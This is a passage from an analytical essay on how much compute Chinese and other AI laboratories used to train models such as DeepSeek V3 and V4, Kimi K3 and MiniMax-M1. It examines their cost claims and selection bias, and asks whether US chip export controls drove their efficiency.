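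| V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | Apr 2026 | 49B × 33T | 9.7e24 | — |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | Jul 2026 | 104B × undisclosed | perhaps 1e25 to 2e25 | — |
| A.X K2 (SK Telecom) | Aug 2026 | 33B × 8.2T | 1.6e24 | — |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro (Xiaomi) | Sep 2026 | — | — | — |
| K2-Horizon 375B | Nov 2026 | 23B × — | — | — |
| Mistral Large 4 (Mistral) | 2026 | — | — | — |

Kimi K2, A.X K2 and K2-Horizon are unrelated models with similar names. The range for Kimi K3 is based on the assumption that Moonshot used between 15.5 trillion tokens, as it did for Kimi K2, and 33 trillion, as DeepSeek did for V4 Pro.

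V3 was not the only model to come close to the frontier with little compute. Every compute figure in the table is at or below the usual estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, of about 2e25 FLOP. Several of these laboratories still came within months of the frontier. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 was about five months behind on Epoch AI's index, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was a little over three months behind on the Artificial Analysis index.

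But laboratories have also trained weaker models with the same amount of compute. Olmo 3 32B competes with other open models of its size but is well short of the frontier. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) claims only that its model is competitive with leading open-weight models.

### What the cost claims cover

MiniMax has the lowest advertised cost. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports a rental cost of $534,700 for three weeks of reinforcement learning on 512 H800 chips. At $2 per chip per hour, that pays for about 267,000 GPU-hours, or 22 days on 512 chips, which is consistent with the reported three weeks. This GPU-hour total is 1.8 times what DeepSeek reported for turning V3 into R1.

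The $534,700 figure leaves out most of the work. Before the reinforcement learning, MiniMax trained its older model, MiniMax-Text-01, on another 7.5 trillion tokens. If its chips did as much arithmetic per hour as DeepSeek's did for V3, this step took about 1.7 million GPU-hours and cost $3.3 million, six times the advertised amount. The original training of MiniMax-Text-01 was a further cost. By Denain and Wu's count, the $534,700 is about 0.4% of what MiniMax spent on R&D compute in the year to September 2025.

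The $4.6 million figure for Kimi K2 Thinking came from a press report with an unnamed source, and Moonshot has not confirmed it. The source may have been quoting the cost of pre-training the base model, Kimi K2, which would leave out the later training that made it a reasoning model. Kimi K2 took 3.0e24 FLOP. At V3's rate of FLOP per GPU-hour, that would need about 2.4 million GPU-hours, or $4.8 million at $2 an hour. Someone could also have arrived at the figure by doing the same calculation from the published design.

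The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, documented its costs better than any company in the table. It trained Olmo 3 on 1,024 H100 chips for about 56 days, or 1.38 million GPU-hours. It also released the training data and code, so outsiders can count the tokens, which they cannot do for V3. At $2 per GPU-hour, Olmo 3 cost about $2.4 million per 1e24 FLOP, and V3 cost about $1.7 million. The designs and chips differ, so the two figures should not match exactly, but a similar cost at such an open laboratory makes DeepSeek's claim easier to believe.

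A fully open model can have costs outside its final run. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six models whose developers released the weights, data, training logs and code. The developers prepared about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text for pre-training. At DeepSeek's price for V4 Flash, $0.28 per million output tokens, generating that much text would cost $2.8 million. Training the largest of the six models on it would take about 1.4e24 FLOP, or $2.2 million at V3's rates. The developers may have paid much less to generate their text, but counting only the final run could leave out half the total cost.

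### How independent are the cases?

Because the laboratories shared methods for training cheaply, the thirteen models are weaker evidence than they would be if each laboratory had found its own. Moonshot built Kimi K2 seven months after DeepSeek published V3's design, and kept V3's latent attention and mixture of experts. *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), a set of notes on Moonshot's paper, reports that the main change was an increase from 256 to 384 experts, with each token still sent to only 8 of them. Moonshot's experiments showed that, for a fixed amount of arithmetic, having more experts to choose from improved text prediction. Kimi K2 therefore has 55% more parameters than V3 but took about 10% less compute.

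Methods also spread from Moonshot to DeepSeek. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that in Moonshot's earlier experiments, models trained with the Muon optimiser did much better than models of the same size trained with AdamW on the same compute. DeepSeek then adopted Muon for V4.

MiniMax tried GRPO, the reinforcement learning method DeepSeek used for R1, but had to change it because it hurt MiniMax's model. The company traced the problem to GRPO's cap on updates, which discarded rare tokens such as "Wait" and "However" that often begin a useful change of direction in the reasoning. MiniMax's replacement limits the weight of such tokens without dropping them. In a test on a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, the new method reached the same mathematics score as DAPO, a rival to GRPO, in half as many training steps.

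MiniMax reported that the finished M1 matched or beat the original R1 overall, but M1 came out five months later. It trailed DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1 in mathematics and coding competitions, and matched or beat the update at using tools and handling long inputs.

These laboratories are therefore more like one group of researchers sharing published work than a set of separate trials. Their similar results are good evidence that V3's published methods work for other teams, but weaker evidence that any team could have found those methods cheaply.

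### What DeepSeek's extra compute bought

V4 Pro is DeepSeek's second attempt, with about three times V3's compute:

6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7e24 FLOP

At V3's rate of work per GPU-hour, that would take 7.8 million GPU-hours and cost about $16 million. DeepSeek's account of V4's pre-training includes neither GPU-hours nor a cost.

The larger budget did not bring DeepSeek closer to the frontier. V3 was about three and a half months behind on Epoch AI's index, and independent tests put V4 Pro five to eight months behind. Other companies were also spending more. DeepSeek's compute grew about 2.9-fold in the 16 months between the two models, or 2.2-fold a year. OpenAI's total compute budget roughly tripled between 2025 and 2026, according to Epoch AI.

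A comparison inside V4 says more about compute itself. V4 Flash and V4 Pro came from the same company on the same day, with nearly the same design and amount of text, but Pro took 3.9 times as much compute. Skill, date and access to stronger models' outputs are about as equal here as they can be between two large models. *DeepSeek-V4* gives scores for both before post-training:

| Benchmark | V4 Flash | V4 Pro |
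|---|---|---|
| FACTS Parametric (recall of facts) | 33.9 | 62.6 |
| SimpleQA Verified (recall of facts) | 30.1 | 55.2 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 46.5 | 53.9 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 57.4 | 64.5 |
| LongBench-V2 (long documents) | 44.7 | 51.5 |
| BigCodeBench (programming) | 56.8 | 59.2 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 88.7 | 90.1 |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 86.9 | 87.5 |
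| MGSM (school mathematics in several languages) | 85.7 | 84.4 |

Pro scored higher on 21 of the 24 benchmarks DeepSeek ran, lower on 2, and within 0.3 points on the other. It recalled almost twice as many facts, but most of its other gains were only a few points, partly because scores on tests like MMLU are already close to the maximum. Pro also has 5.6 times as many parameters in total, so the effects of more arithmetic and more storage cannot be separated in this comparison.

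*JFinBench* (2026) also found a link between size and knowledge in other laboratories' models. It tested nine open-weight models on questions from Japanese financial certification exams, and scores tended to rise with total parameters (a correlation of 0.82). But DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash beat Kimi K2.6, MiMo-V2.6-Pro and Mistral Large 4, which each have about a trillion parameters, roughly twice as many as V4.1 Flash.

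Post-training can outweigh a large difference in pre-training compute. On 31 July 2026 DeepSeek released a new version of V4 Flash with the same architecture and a new round of fine-tuning. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports that its score on the Artificial Analysis index rose from 40 to 50, passing the 44 scored by V4 Pro, which had used nearly four times as much pre-training compute. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of tasks in a command-line environment, it rose from 61.8% to 82.7%. DeepSeek has not explained what it changed or how much compute it used, and Pro might have gained as much from the same fine-tuning.

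### Large budgets with ordinary results

Maverick, the stronger of the two Llama 4 models Meta released in April 2025, looks like another low-cost model from a rich company. By Meta's figures, it uses 17 billion parameters per token and trained on about 22 trillion tokens in 2.38 million GPU-hours. That is 2.2e24 FLOP, two thirds of V3's compute, and Meta claimed that Maverick matched V3 on reasoning and coding. Llama 4 is often cited as an example of heavy spending with a weak result, though the spending is harder to establish.

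Meta previewed a much larger model, Behemoth, on the same day. It has 288 billion active parameters and was trained on about 30 trillion tokens, which took about 5e25 FLOP, some 16 times V3's compute. Meta used Behemoth as a teacher for Maverick, so Maverick's low figure leaves out Behemoth's training compute. Meta has not released Behemoth, which suggests that the model was disappointing but doesn't show how good it was.

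The evidence on xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, is clearer. Epoch AI estimates that training it took between 4e26 and 5e26 FLOP, or 120 to 150 times as much compute as V3. In Scher's data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with a tenth of the compute. Still, Grok 3 reached the frontier less than two years after Elon Musk founded xAI. The new company may have used more chips to make up for not having years of accumulated methods, in which case the money would have been well spent from xAI's point of view.

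Moonshot's Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen models may have been trained with similar compute. Asianet Newsable's *BABA Stock At Near Two-Month Highs* relays a Bloomberg report that Moonshot trains and runs its models on about 20,000 Nvidia chips leased from Alibaba, one of its main investors. Some Alibaba staff were reportedly disappointed that Kimi beat Qwen on several benchmarks, because the two teams had comparable training resources. The claim rests on unnamed sources, and "comparable" could still allow for a large difference. If the claim is right, the gap between Kimi and Qwen must come from staff, methods, data or training on other models' outputs, not from the number of chips.

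Large models sometimes perform only slightly better than small ones from the same developer. Thinking Machines' Inkling Small has less than a third of the parameters of the company's flagship model, Inkling, but scored 40 on the Artificial Analysis index, one point below Inkling.

### The laboratories missing from the table

The table contains mostly successes, because cheap but mediocre models get little coverage. To estimate roughly how much this matters, suppose twenty laboratories each train a model with the same compute, and about two thirds of them are within a factor of 2 of typical efficiency (a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale). On average, the best of the twenty will look about 3.6 times as efficient as a typical one, and the best of five about 2.2 times.

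These numbers are as large as the advantage left to explain. If the field improves fourfold a year, V3 is still ahead by a factor of 3.4 after adjusting for its later date. Picking the best of twenty equally funded laboratories could produce a gap that large even if DeepSeek's methods were no better on average than the others'. Nobody knows how many laboratories tried or how widely their efficiency varied.

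DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have each released several strong models, which is harder to explain by luck than a single success. They probably have lasting advantages in staff, data or methods, so their results are still a poor guide to what an average laboratory would achieve with the same money.

Some of the known failures happened at successful laboratories. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek-V4* cites a report by the Chinese outlet 36Kr, based on insiders, that DeepSeek had a serious training failure in mid-2025, before V4. The 9.7e24 FLOP figure excludes any compute spent on that attempt. SK Telecom trained its previous model, A.X K1, on about 10 trillion tokens, more than it used for A.X K2, yet A.X K1 scored over 30 points lower on some benchmarks. The company credits better data processing for much of the improvement. Few people outside Korea would cite A.X K1 in a debate about cheap training,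 although a fair sample would include results like it.

Developers also choose which models to compare theirs with. The largest K2-Horizon model ranks first or second on most agentic and coding benchmarks, but against only four other open-weight models: GLM-5.2, MiniMax M3, Nemotron 3 Ultra and Inkling. The comparison leaves out Kimi K3, which scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index in July, when GLM-5.2 scored 51.

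The expensive models people cite are a selected group too. People cite Llama 4 and Grok 3 because their results were disappointing or looked wasteful, but most of the best models come from companies with very large budgets. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 60 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59, according to The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5*. Kimi K3 was the only model in the top four from outside the United States.

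### What a tenfold difference in compute is worth

Models trained with similar compute differ a great deal in quality, and models trained with very different amounts sometimes score about the same. Compute still matters, but capability rises with its logarithm, so even many times more compute adds only a limited number of points.

In the formula from Ho, Denain and colleagues, ten times the compute raises a model's score by 0.168 × ln(10), or about 0.39, if methods stay the same. V3 scores 0.31 above GPT-4 on that scale and about 7 points above it on Epoch AI's index, so a rise of 0.39 is about 9 index points. The frontier rose 24 points in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Ten times the compute therefore equals about 11 months of frontier progress, or 8 to 13 months across the range of Ho, Denain and colleagues' estimates.

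This explains much of the puzzle that V3 posed. A laboratory with a tenth of the leader's compute and equally good methods should be about a year behind, which is a small gap on many tests. By the same calculation, V4 Pro's lag of five to eight months corresponds to having between a third and a sixth of the leaders' compute. If the leading models of early 2026 took more than about 5e25 FLOP to train, DeepSeek was getting more from each operation than the leaders were, through better methods or help from the leaders' models.

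Grok 3 scored well below the formula's prediction, which is a reason not to rely on the formula too heavily. Grok 3 used about 140 times V3's compute, which should have added 19 points to V3's 133, for a score of 152. That is above the 150 that GPT-5 reached six months after Grok 3, but Grok 3 only matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a much weaker model than GPT-5. Either xAI's methods were less efficient than DeepSeek's, or extra compute raises scores less at that scale than it did for the Meta models from which the researchers estimated the 0.168.

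### The cheap laboratories are spending more

The growth is clearest at Moonshot. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that a Moonshot model was the largest open model for nine of the previous twelve months. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, against about a trillion for Kimi K2. Wallstreetcn's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, a Chinese financial news site's explanation of the pre-training, puts K3's active parameters at 104 billion. It notes that Moonshot disclosed no chip count, token total or GPU-hours, and its guess is that the company's resources are similar to DeepSeek's.

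If K3 took between 1e25 and 2e25 FLOP, it used 3 to 7 times K2's compute. At V3's rate of work, the run would have cost $16 million to $33 million. Moonshot says that a better design and better training and data recipes made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2. On these figures, Moonshot narrowed the gap mainly by scaling up, since more compute accounts for 56% to 68% of the increase in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. The efficiency gain of 2.5 times in a year is below the lowest published estimate of the yearly trend, which is about 3 times.

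DeepSeek is trying to do the same. According to 36Kr, it opened to outside investors in April 2026 partly because it needed money to train larger models, and postponed work on image and video generation because it was short of computing power and cash. Z.ai's GLM-5 took about twice as much compute as V3.

Serving customers also takes more chips. Moonshot suspended new subscriptions after K3's launch because the influx of users strained its computing capacity, according to DIGITIMES's *Kimi K3 surge traces to Moonshot AI's GTC roadmap* (2026).

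Some models are still trained cheaply. V4 Flash took about three quarters of V3's compute, and A.X K2 took half. The updated V4 Flash came within 10 points of Claude Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis index. But the laboratories closest to the frontier no longer train on V3's budget. If Moonshot does lease 20,000 chips from Alibaba, it has almost ten times as many as DeepSeek used for V3, and at $2 an hour each they would cost about $350 million a year.

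## Did the shortage of chips cause the efficiency?

The laboratories that came close to the frontier with little compute are now using more, so they probably did not use so little in 2024 because they preferred to. For the Chinese laboratories, an obvious reason is that the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Some people concluded from V3 that the restrictions had backfired, because a shortage of chips forced DeepSeek to find better methods. Others think DeepSeek was a good laboratory that would have built stronger models sooner with more chips.

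### What the controls restricted

If the low-cost models are a natural experiment, the export controls are the treatment. The US government applied them to all of China to limit its access to chips useful for advanced AI and military purposes, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

| Date | Decision | Effect on Nvidia's sales to China |
|---|---|---|
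| October 2022 | First US rule on advanced AI chips | Ended sales of the A100 and H100; Nvidia designed the H800 to comply |
| October 2023 | Tighter US rule | Ended sales of the H800; Nvidia designed the much slower H20 |
| 2025 | US licence requirement for the H20 | Nvidia took a charge of billions of dollars on its stock |
| January 2026 | US case-by-case review for the H200 | Approved customers could buy a chip more powerful than the H800 |
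| November 2026 | Nvidia's decision to stop shipping Hopper chips | Ended sales of the H200 |

The H800 is essentially an H100 with slower links to other chips. This slows training runs that move a lot of data between chips, but barely reduces the arithmetic each chip can do.

The US decision to allow H200 sales to China came too late to affect V3 and probably V4. President Trump announced it in December 2025, with the US government taking a 25% fee. A January rule then replaced the presumption of refusal with a review of each application (Pillsbury, 2026). Shipments were still stalled in February, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Herald, and V4 came out in April.

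Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to Chinese customers in the quarter to 25 October 2026. But Financial Express reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. That is about 290 times the number of chips DeepSeek used to train V3. Beijing restricts imports to encourage companies to use Chinese chips, so Chinese policy, rather than US controls, caused part of the shortage in 2026.

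### How much of the shortage reached DeepSeek

The export rules limited new purchases but left companies the chips they already had, such as High-Flyer's A100s. Nvidia says DeepSeek acquired its H800s lawfully. According to a Reuters report carried by CTV News, DeepSeek attracted some of China's best researchers partly because it was one of the few Chinese companies with an A100 cluster. Its skill therefore depended partly on its compute from the start, which breaks the first condition for a natural experiment.

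The shortage also did not determine the size of V3's final training run, which would have used less than 1% of the computing that the 50,000 chips estimated by Patel and colleagues could do in a year. A shortage could still have limited the number of experiments before that run.

For V4, US officials allege that DeepSeek got around the controls by using Blackwells, the generation of chips after Hopper. Nvidia needs a US licence to export them to China. According to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), The Information reported in December 2025, from unnamed sources, that smugglers had dismantled Blackwell servers in other countries after inspection and shipped the parts to China. Nvidia called this "farfetched" and said it had seen no substantiation.

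Two months later, a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its upcoming model on Blackwells, probably at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official did not say how the government knew or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips, according to Arab News. DeepSeek did not respond and Nvidia declined to comment. When V4 came out, its technical report did not name its training chips, although V3's report had, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026).

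In November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, presented technical evidence in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. Before training starts, software fills a model's parameters with pseudo-random numbers. The same starting number, or seed, always produces the same sequence, but each number's position in the model depends on how many processor cores the chip has. Some parameters barely change during training, so the finished model keeps traces of the original pattern.

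DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations of seeds and layouts for ones that reproduced these traces. Both V4 models, two Kimi K3 models, MiniMax-M3 and Ant Group's Ling-3.1-flash matched Blackwell chips, while V3 matched Hopper. In all 24 cases where developers had named their hardware, the method gave the same answer. DePue also repeated the step for V4 Flash on real chips. A Blackwell reproduced 461 of the 469 rows of parameters he tested, 445 of them exactly, and an H100 could not reproduce them, according to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026).

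The traces identify the kind of chip that created the starting values, but they do not prove that the same kind did the training, or show where the chip was or who owned it. According to The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026), Chinese companies can rent Blackwells in other countries, which was not illegal at the time as far as Tom's Hardware could tell. Soha adds that DePue has not named the researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic who he says checked his results, and that no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips.

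The Vanguard found no comment from any of the four companies. Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump's chip remarks* quotes a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman calling the US measures "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", a general objection that does not address the claim about V4. On this evidence, DeepSeek very probably had access to Blackwells when it made V4, but nobody has shown publicly that it broke the law to get them.

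A final training run doesn't need many chips. Unemployment Labs estimates that V4 Pro took 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells for two to three months, with a range of 750 to 6,000. Export controls could stop nearly all shipments and still let that many through. They would do more to limit experiments and service to customers, which together need far more chips than a final run.

Other Chinese companies had different ways to get compute. Senator Maria Cantwell cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. The US Commerce Department issued a rule against such remote access on 16 November 2026. Eastland and Diaz's *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* reports that a week later the department restricted sales to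 a Singapore unit of Alibaba over the risk of diversion, and that Alibaba denied ever diverting restricted chips.

The US government may not have enforced the rules consistently either. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* cites four people familiar with the Commerce Department's enforcement arm, who said dozens of investigations into Nvidia chips nearly stopped in 2025. A spokesman for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called any claim that Lutnick interfered "completely false". The strength of the controls therefore varied by company and year, in ways outsiders can't measure.

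### More attention to saving compute

*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) examines whether Chinese developers and researchers responded to the controls. It counts forks, which are copies of GitHub software repositories that developers make, usually to change them. It compares fork counts in the weeks around four US policy events: the CHIPS Act in August 2022, the chip rules of October 2022 and October 2023, and a further revision in December 2024.

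Around these events, forks of repositories related to language models rose by 0.143 per repository per week in activity linked to China, or one extra fork every 7 weeks, and by 0.012 in activity linked to the United States, or one every 83 weeks. The analysis also compares these changes with changes in other repositories, to remove the effect of anything that influenced all Chinese activity on GitHub.

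Jin and colleagues claim only an association, and their method gives good reason not to claim more. They guessed each developer's region from the time of day, counting everything up to hour 17 as Chinese and everything later as American. If the hours are in Universal Time, as in GitHub's public data, the Chinese group includes the whole European working day and the morning in New York.

Other events fall close to the policy dates. DeepSeek's V3 came out 24 days after the December 2024 revision. If developers rushed to copy V3's code, the study may have counted their forks as a response to the export rule. The CHIPS Act is also an odd choice of event, since its main purpose is to support chip-making in the United States.

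The study also counted research papers on saving compute, such as papers about smaller models, cheaper fine-tuning and running models on phones. After the October 2022 rule, China's output on these topics rose relative to the American output. The measure is

(China − US) in a given quarter − (China − US) in the third quarter of 2022

where each term is a number of author contributions to papers. It does not adjust for how many AI papers each country produces. Suppose both countries started with 100 such contributions a quarter, and that all AI research then tripled in China and doubled in the United States. China would have 300 and the United States 200, so the measure would rise by 100 although neither country had changed its priorities.

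Even a perfect version of this study would measure attention rather than efficiency, because a developer can create a fork with one click without ever training a model. To show that scarcity made Chinese models more efficient, a study would have to compare how much compute models needed to reach the same scores before and after the controls.

### Does finding better methods take many chips?

If research on efficiency needs a lot of compute, a shortage of chips should slow it down. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* tests this for 36 methods that Meta or DeepSeek used to pre-train their models. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute took the paper that introduced each method, added up the FLOP used in its experiments and noted the speed of the hardware.

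Most of the methods took little compute to develop. The experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4e19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips, roughly 1/80,000 of V3's pre-training compute. Nine of the 36 methods took almost no arithmetic, because they are faster ways to do the same calculation and researchers can check them without training a whole model. Some of these nine still needed many chips at once. For example, ZeRO, a way of spreading training over many chips, was developed on hardware about as fast as 50 H100s.

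Barnett then found that researchers could still have developed about half of the methods with no more than eight H100s, or with no more total compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2. He concludes that US export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries.

DeepSeek's computing power was far above such limits. By Barnett's conversion, the 10,000 A100s that High-Flyer bought before the controls could do about 3.1 million TFLOP/s (trillion operations per second). He estimates that, if the trend continues, half of new methods will need more than about 1 million TFLOP/s in 2028.

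The study probably understates the compute that a laboratory needs, as Barnett acknowledges. It leaves out failed experiments and the later work of checking that a method holds up in a large model. DeepSeek's comparison of 8-bit and 16-bit training was a check of this kind. The larger test model used about 21 billion parameters per token, so its two runs of roughly a trillion tokens took about

2 × 6 × 21 billion × 1 trillion ≈ 2.5e23 FLOP

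or 8% of V3's pre-training compute. At the speed of V3's chips, this would take the 2,048-chip cluster about four days and an eight-chip machine almost three years. A small team can invent a method like this, but only a laboratory with a large cluster can safely build it into a run costing millions of dollars.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with training compute, so a laboratory that can run only small tests may underrate the methods that help most at full size. The University of Chicago review of large algorithmic advances also suggests that such advances need compute.

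In Barnett's data, the compute used to develop new methods also grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding nine methods that used almost none, while the computation a dollar buys grew only about 1.3-fold. Chip shortages should therefore hurt research more in 2028 than in 2024. However, Barnett cautions that his data come from a time when leading laboratories had plenty of compute, and that researchers short of chips would probably run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones earlier and look for methods that need less compute to test.

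### What the laboratories say about chips

In a note released with V4, DeepSeek said that V4 Pro's throughput was limited "due to constraints on high-end compute" (translated in ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek-V4*). It also said the price would fall significantly once Huawei shipped its Ascend 950 systems in volume later in the year. The shortage is fairly believable, because a company has little to gain from telling customers that it is short of capacity.

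Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations sees the note as evidence that the controls work. He says they have helped give the United States a lead of about seven months, and argues that closing the loopholes would extend it to years. V4's shortage is not enough to support his argument, because a shortage of chips for serving customers does not show how much better V4 would have been with more chips for training.

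A laboratory cannot use the same chips to answer customers and run experiments at the same time. The 36Kr report translated by ChinaTalk also describes a more direct effect on training. V4 was late partly because DeepSeek was moving its training software from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's. One insider said the company was struggling to adapt to the new chips around the time of its failed training run in 2025.

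US controls are only part of the reason for the move to Huawei. ChinaTalk thinks DeepSeek, as China's national champion, was under more pressure than other laboratories to show that Chinese chips could do the job, and that this pressure probably led to the failed run. It says other laboratories used smuggled chips or rented Nvidia chips abroad. If so, DeepSeek's delay came partly from trying to use chips that the other laboratories avoided.

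Other companies describe the same shortage. Moonshot suspended new subscriptions when K3 overloaded its chips, and a Chinese technology blogger quoted by ChinaTalk wrote that a lack of computing power for serving users had limited Z.ai's GLM-5.1. When the United States issued its rule on remote access in November 2026, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said it "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

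Chinese companies have an interest in blaming chips, because that is less embarrassing than blaming their own research. In any case, all of these remarks describe a limit on what the companies could do, which is not evidence that the shortage led anyone to a better method.

### Comparing the explanations

V3's design is the best evidence that scarcity produced efficiency. The H800's main weakness is its slow links between chips. DeepSeek wrote software that lets the chips keep computing while data moves between them, and it limited how many servers each token is sent to. With H100s, DeepSeek would have had less reason to do this work.

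But that work mostly made up for lost speed. V3's large saving came from its mixture-of-experts design, which sends more data between chips than a dense design does, so a company designing only around the H800's slow links would have avoided it. DeepSeek chose it because it cuts the total arithmetic, which appeals to any laboratory that pays for its own chips. Meta, which faced no export controls, used the same kind of design for Llama 4 Maverick, though only after V3 had come out.

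Most of the methods were not responses to a Chinese shortage either. DeepSeek developed 5 of the 17 methods that Barnett catalogued for V3, and he thinks that share is probably too high because companies tend to cite their own work. DeepSeek's other advantage may have been its choice of what to work on. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in an interview translated by ChinaTalk in 2024 that Chinese companies were used to leaving technical innovation to others. DeepSeek put its resources into new architectures instead of adopting Meta's.

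A lack of money could also explain the small budgets. According to ChinaTalk, Gulf states have invested about $100 million in MiniMax and Z.ai together, against about $15 billion in Anthropic and OpenAI. A laboratory with a 150th of the investment would train on fewer chips, and have the same reason to economise, even if it could buy any chip it wanted.

The controls could also have made DeepSeek more efficient while leaving it further behind. Suppose they left a laboratory with a quarter of the chips it would otherwise have had, and that the shortage led it to methods 1.5 times as good. Its effective compute would then be

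0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375

of what it would have been. If tenfold compute is worth about 11 months of frontier progress, the laboratory would be almost five months further behind. To come out even, it would have needed methods four times as good. V3's whole unexplained advantage over the general trend is at most a factor of about 3.4 if methods improve fourfold a year, and that also has to cover DeepSeek's skill and any help from stronger models.

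The chip shortage probably shaped some of DeepSeek's engineering but caused only a small part of its efficiency, and it probably slowed the company down overall. The evidence for the slowdown is stronger than the evidence on efficiency, but it is still indirect because nobody knows how many chips DeepSeek would have bought without export controls.

### What would separate them

Four kinds of observation would help to decide between the explanations.

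| Observation | If scarcity caused the efficiency | If scarcity mainly held laboratories back |
|---|---|---|
| Small laboratories outside China, with no export controls | Need more compute than Chinese ones for the same score | Need about the same |
| A Chinese laboratory gets many more chips | Its methods improve more slowly than before | Its methods improve at least as fast, because it can run more experiments |
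| The controls tighten | Chinese compute per score falls faster than the general trend | The lag grows and the trend does not change |
| Internal records of experiments | Work on a method starts after a purchase of chips falls through | Work on it starts before the rules or for unrelated reasons |

There are too few cases to settle any row. Outside China, SK Telecom's A.X K2 used half as much compute as V3, but it came out 20 months later, when better methods were public. A fair test would compare laboratories with similar budgets and release dates, including those whose models turned out badly.

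Moonshot comes closest to a test of the second row. According to Unemployment Labs, its models match Hopper chips up to Kimi K2.5 and Blackwell chips from K3. K3 also took several times as much compute as K2, and Moonshot reports a 2.5-fold efficiency gain for it, which is below the usual yearly trend. This fits the idea that laboratories economise less when they have more chips. But the efficiency figure is Moonshot's own, for one model, and there is no comparable figure for the year before.

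The newest models that Unemployment Labs could read from Z.ai, Alibaba, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all have fingerprints that match Hopper, the older generation of chips. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 still did about as well as DeepSeek's V4 Pro on the UK AI Security Institute's short cyber tasks, so access to newer chips did not clearly put DeepSeek ahead. Z.ai may have had more of the older chips, but neither company publishes a count.

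The rule on remote access and the end of Nvidia's Hopper shipments came within two days of each other in November 2026, so 2027 should provide a clearer test of the third row. Both changes affect Chinese laboratories but not American ones. Researchers could compare Chinese models from before and after that date with models from small laboratories elsewhere, looking at both compute and scores. A longer lag alone would not show that chips were the cause, because American models are also becoming harder to distil. A faster fall in the compute that Chinese models need would be more informative, because losing access to a strong teacher should slow that fall.
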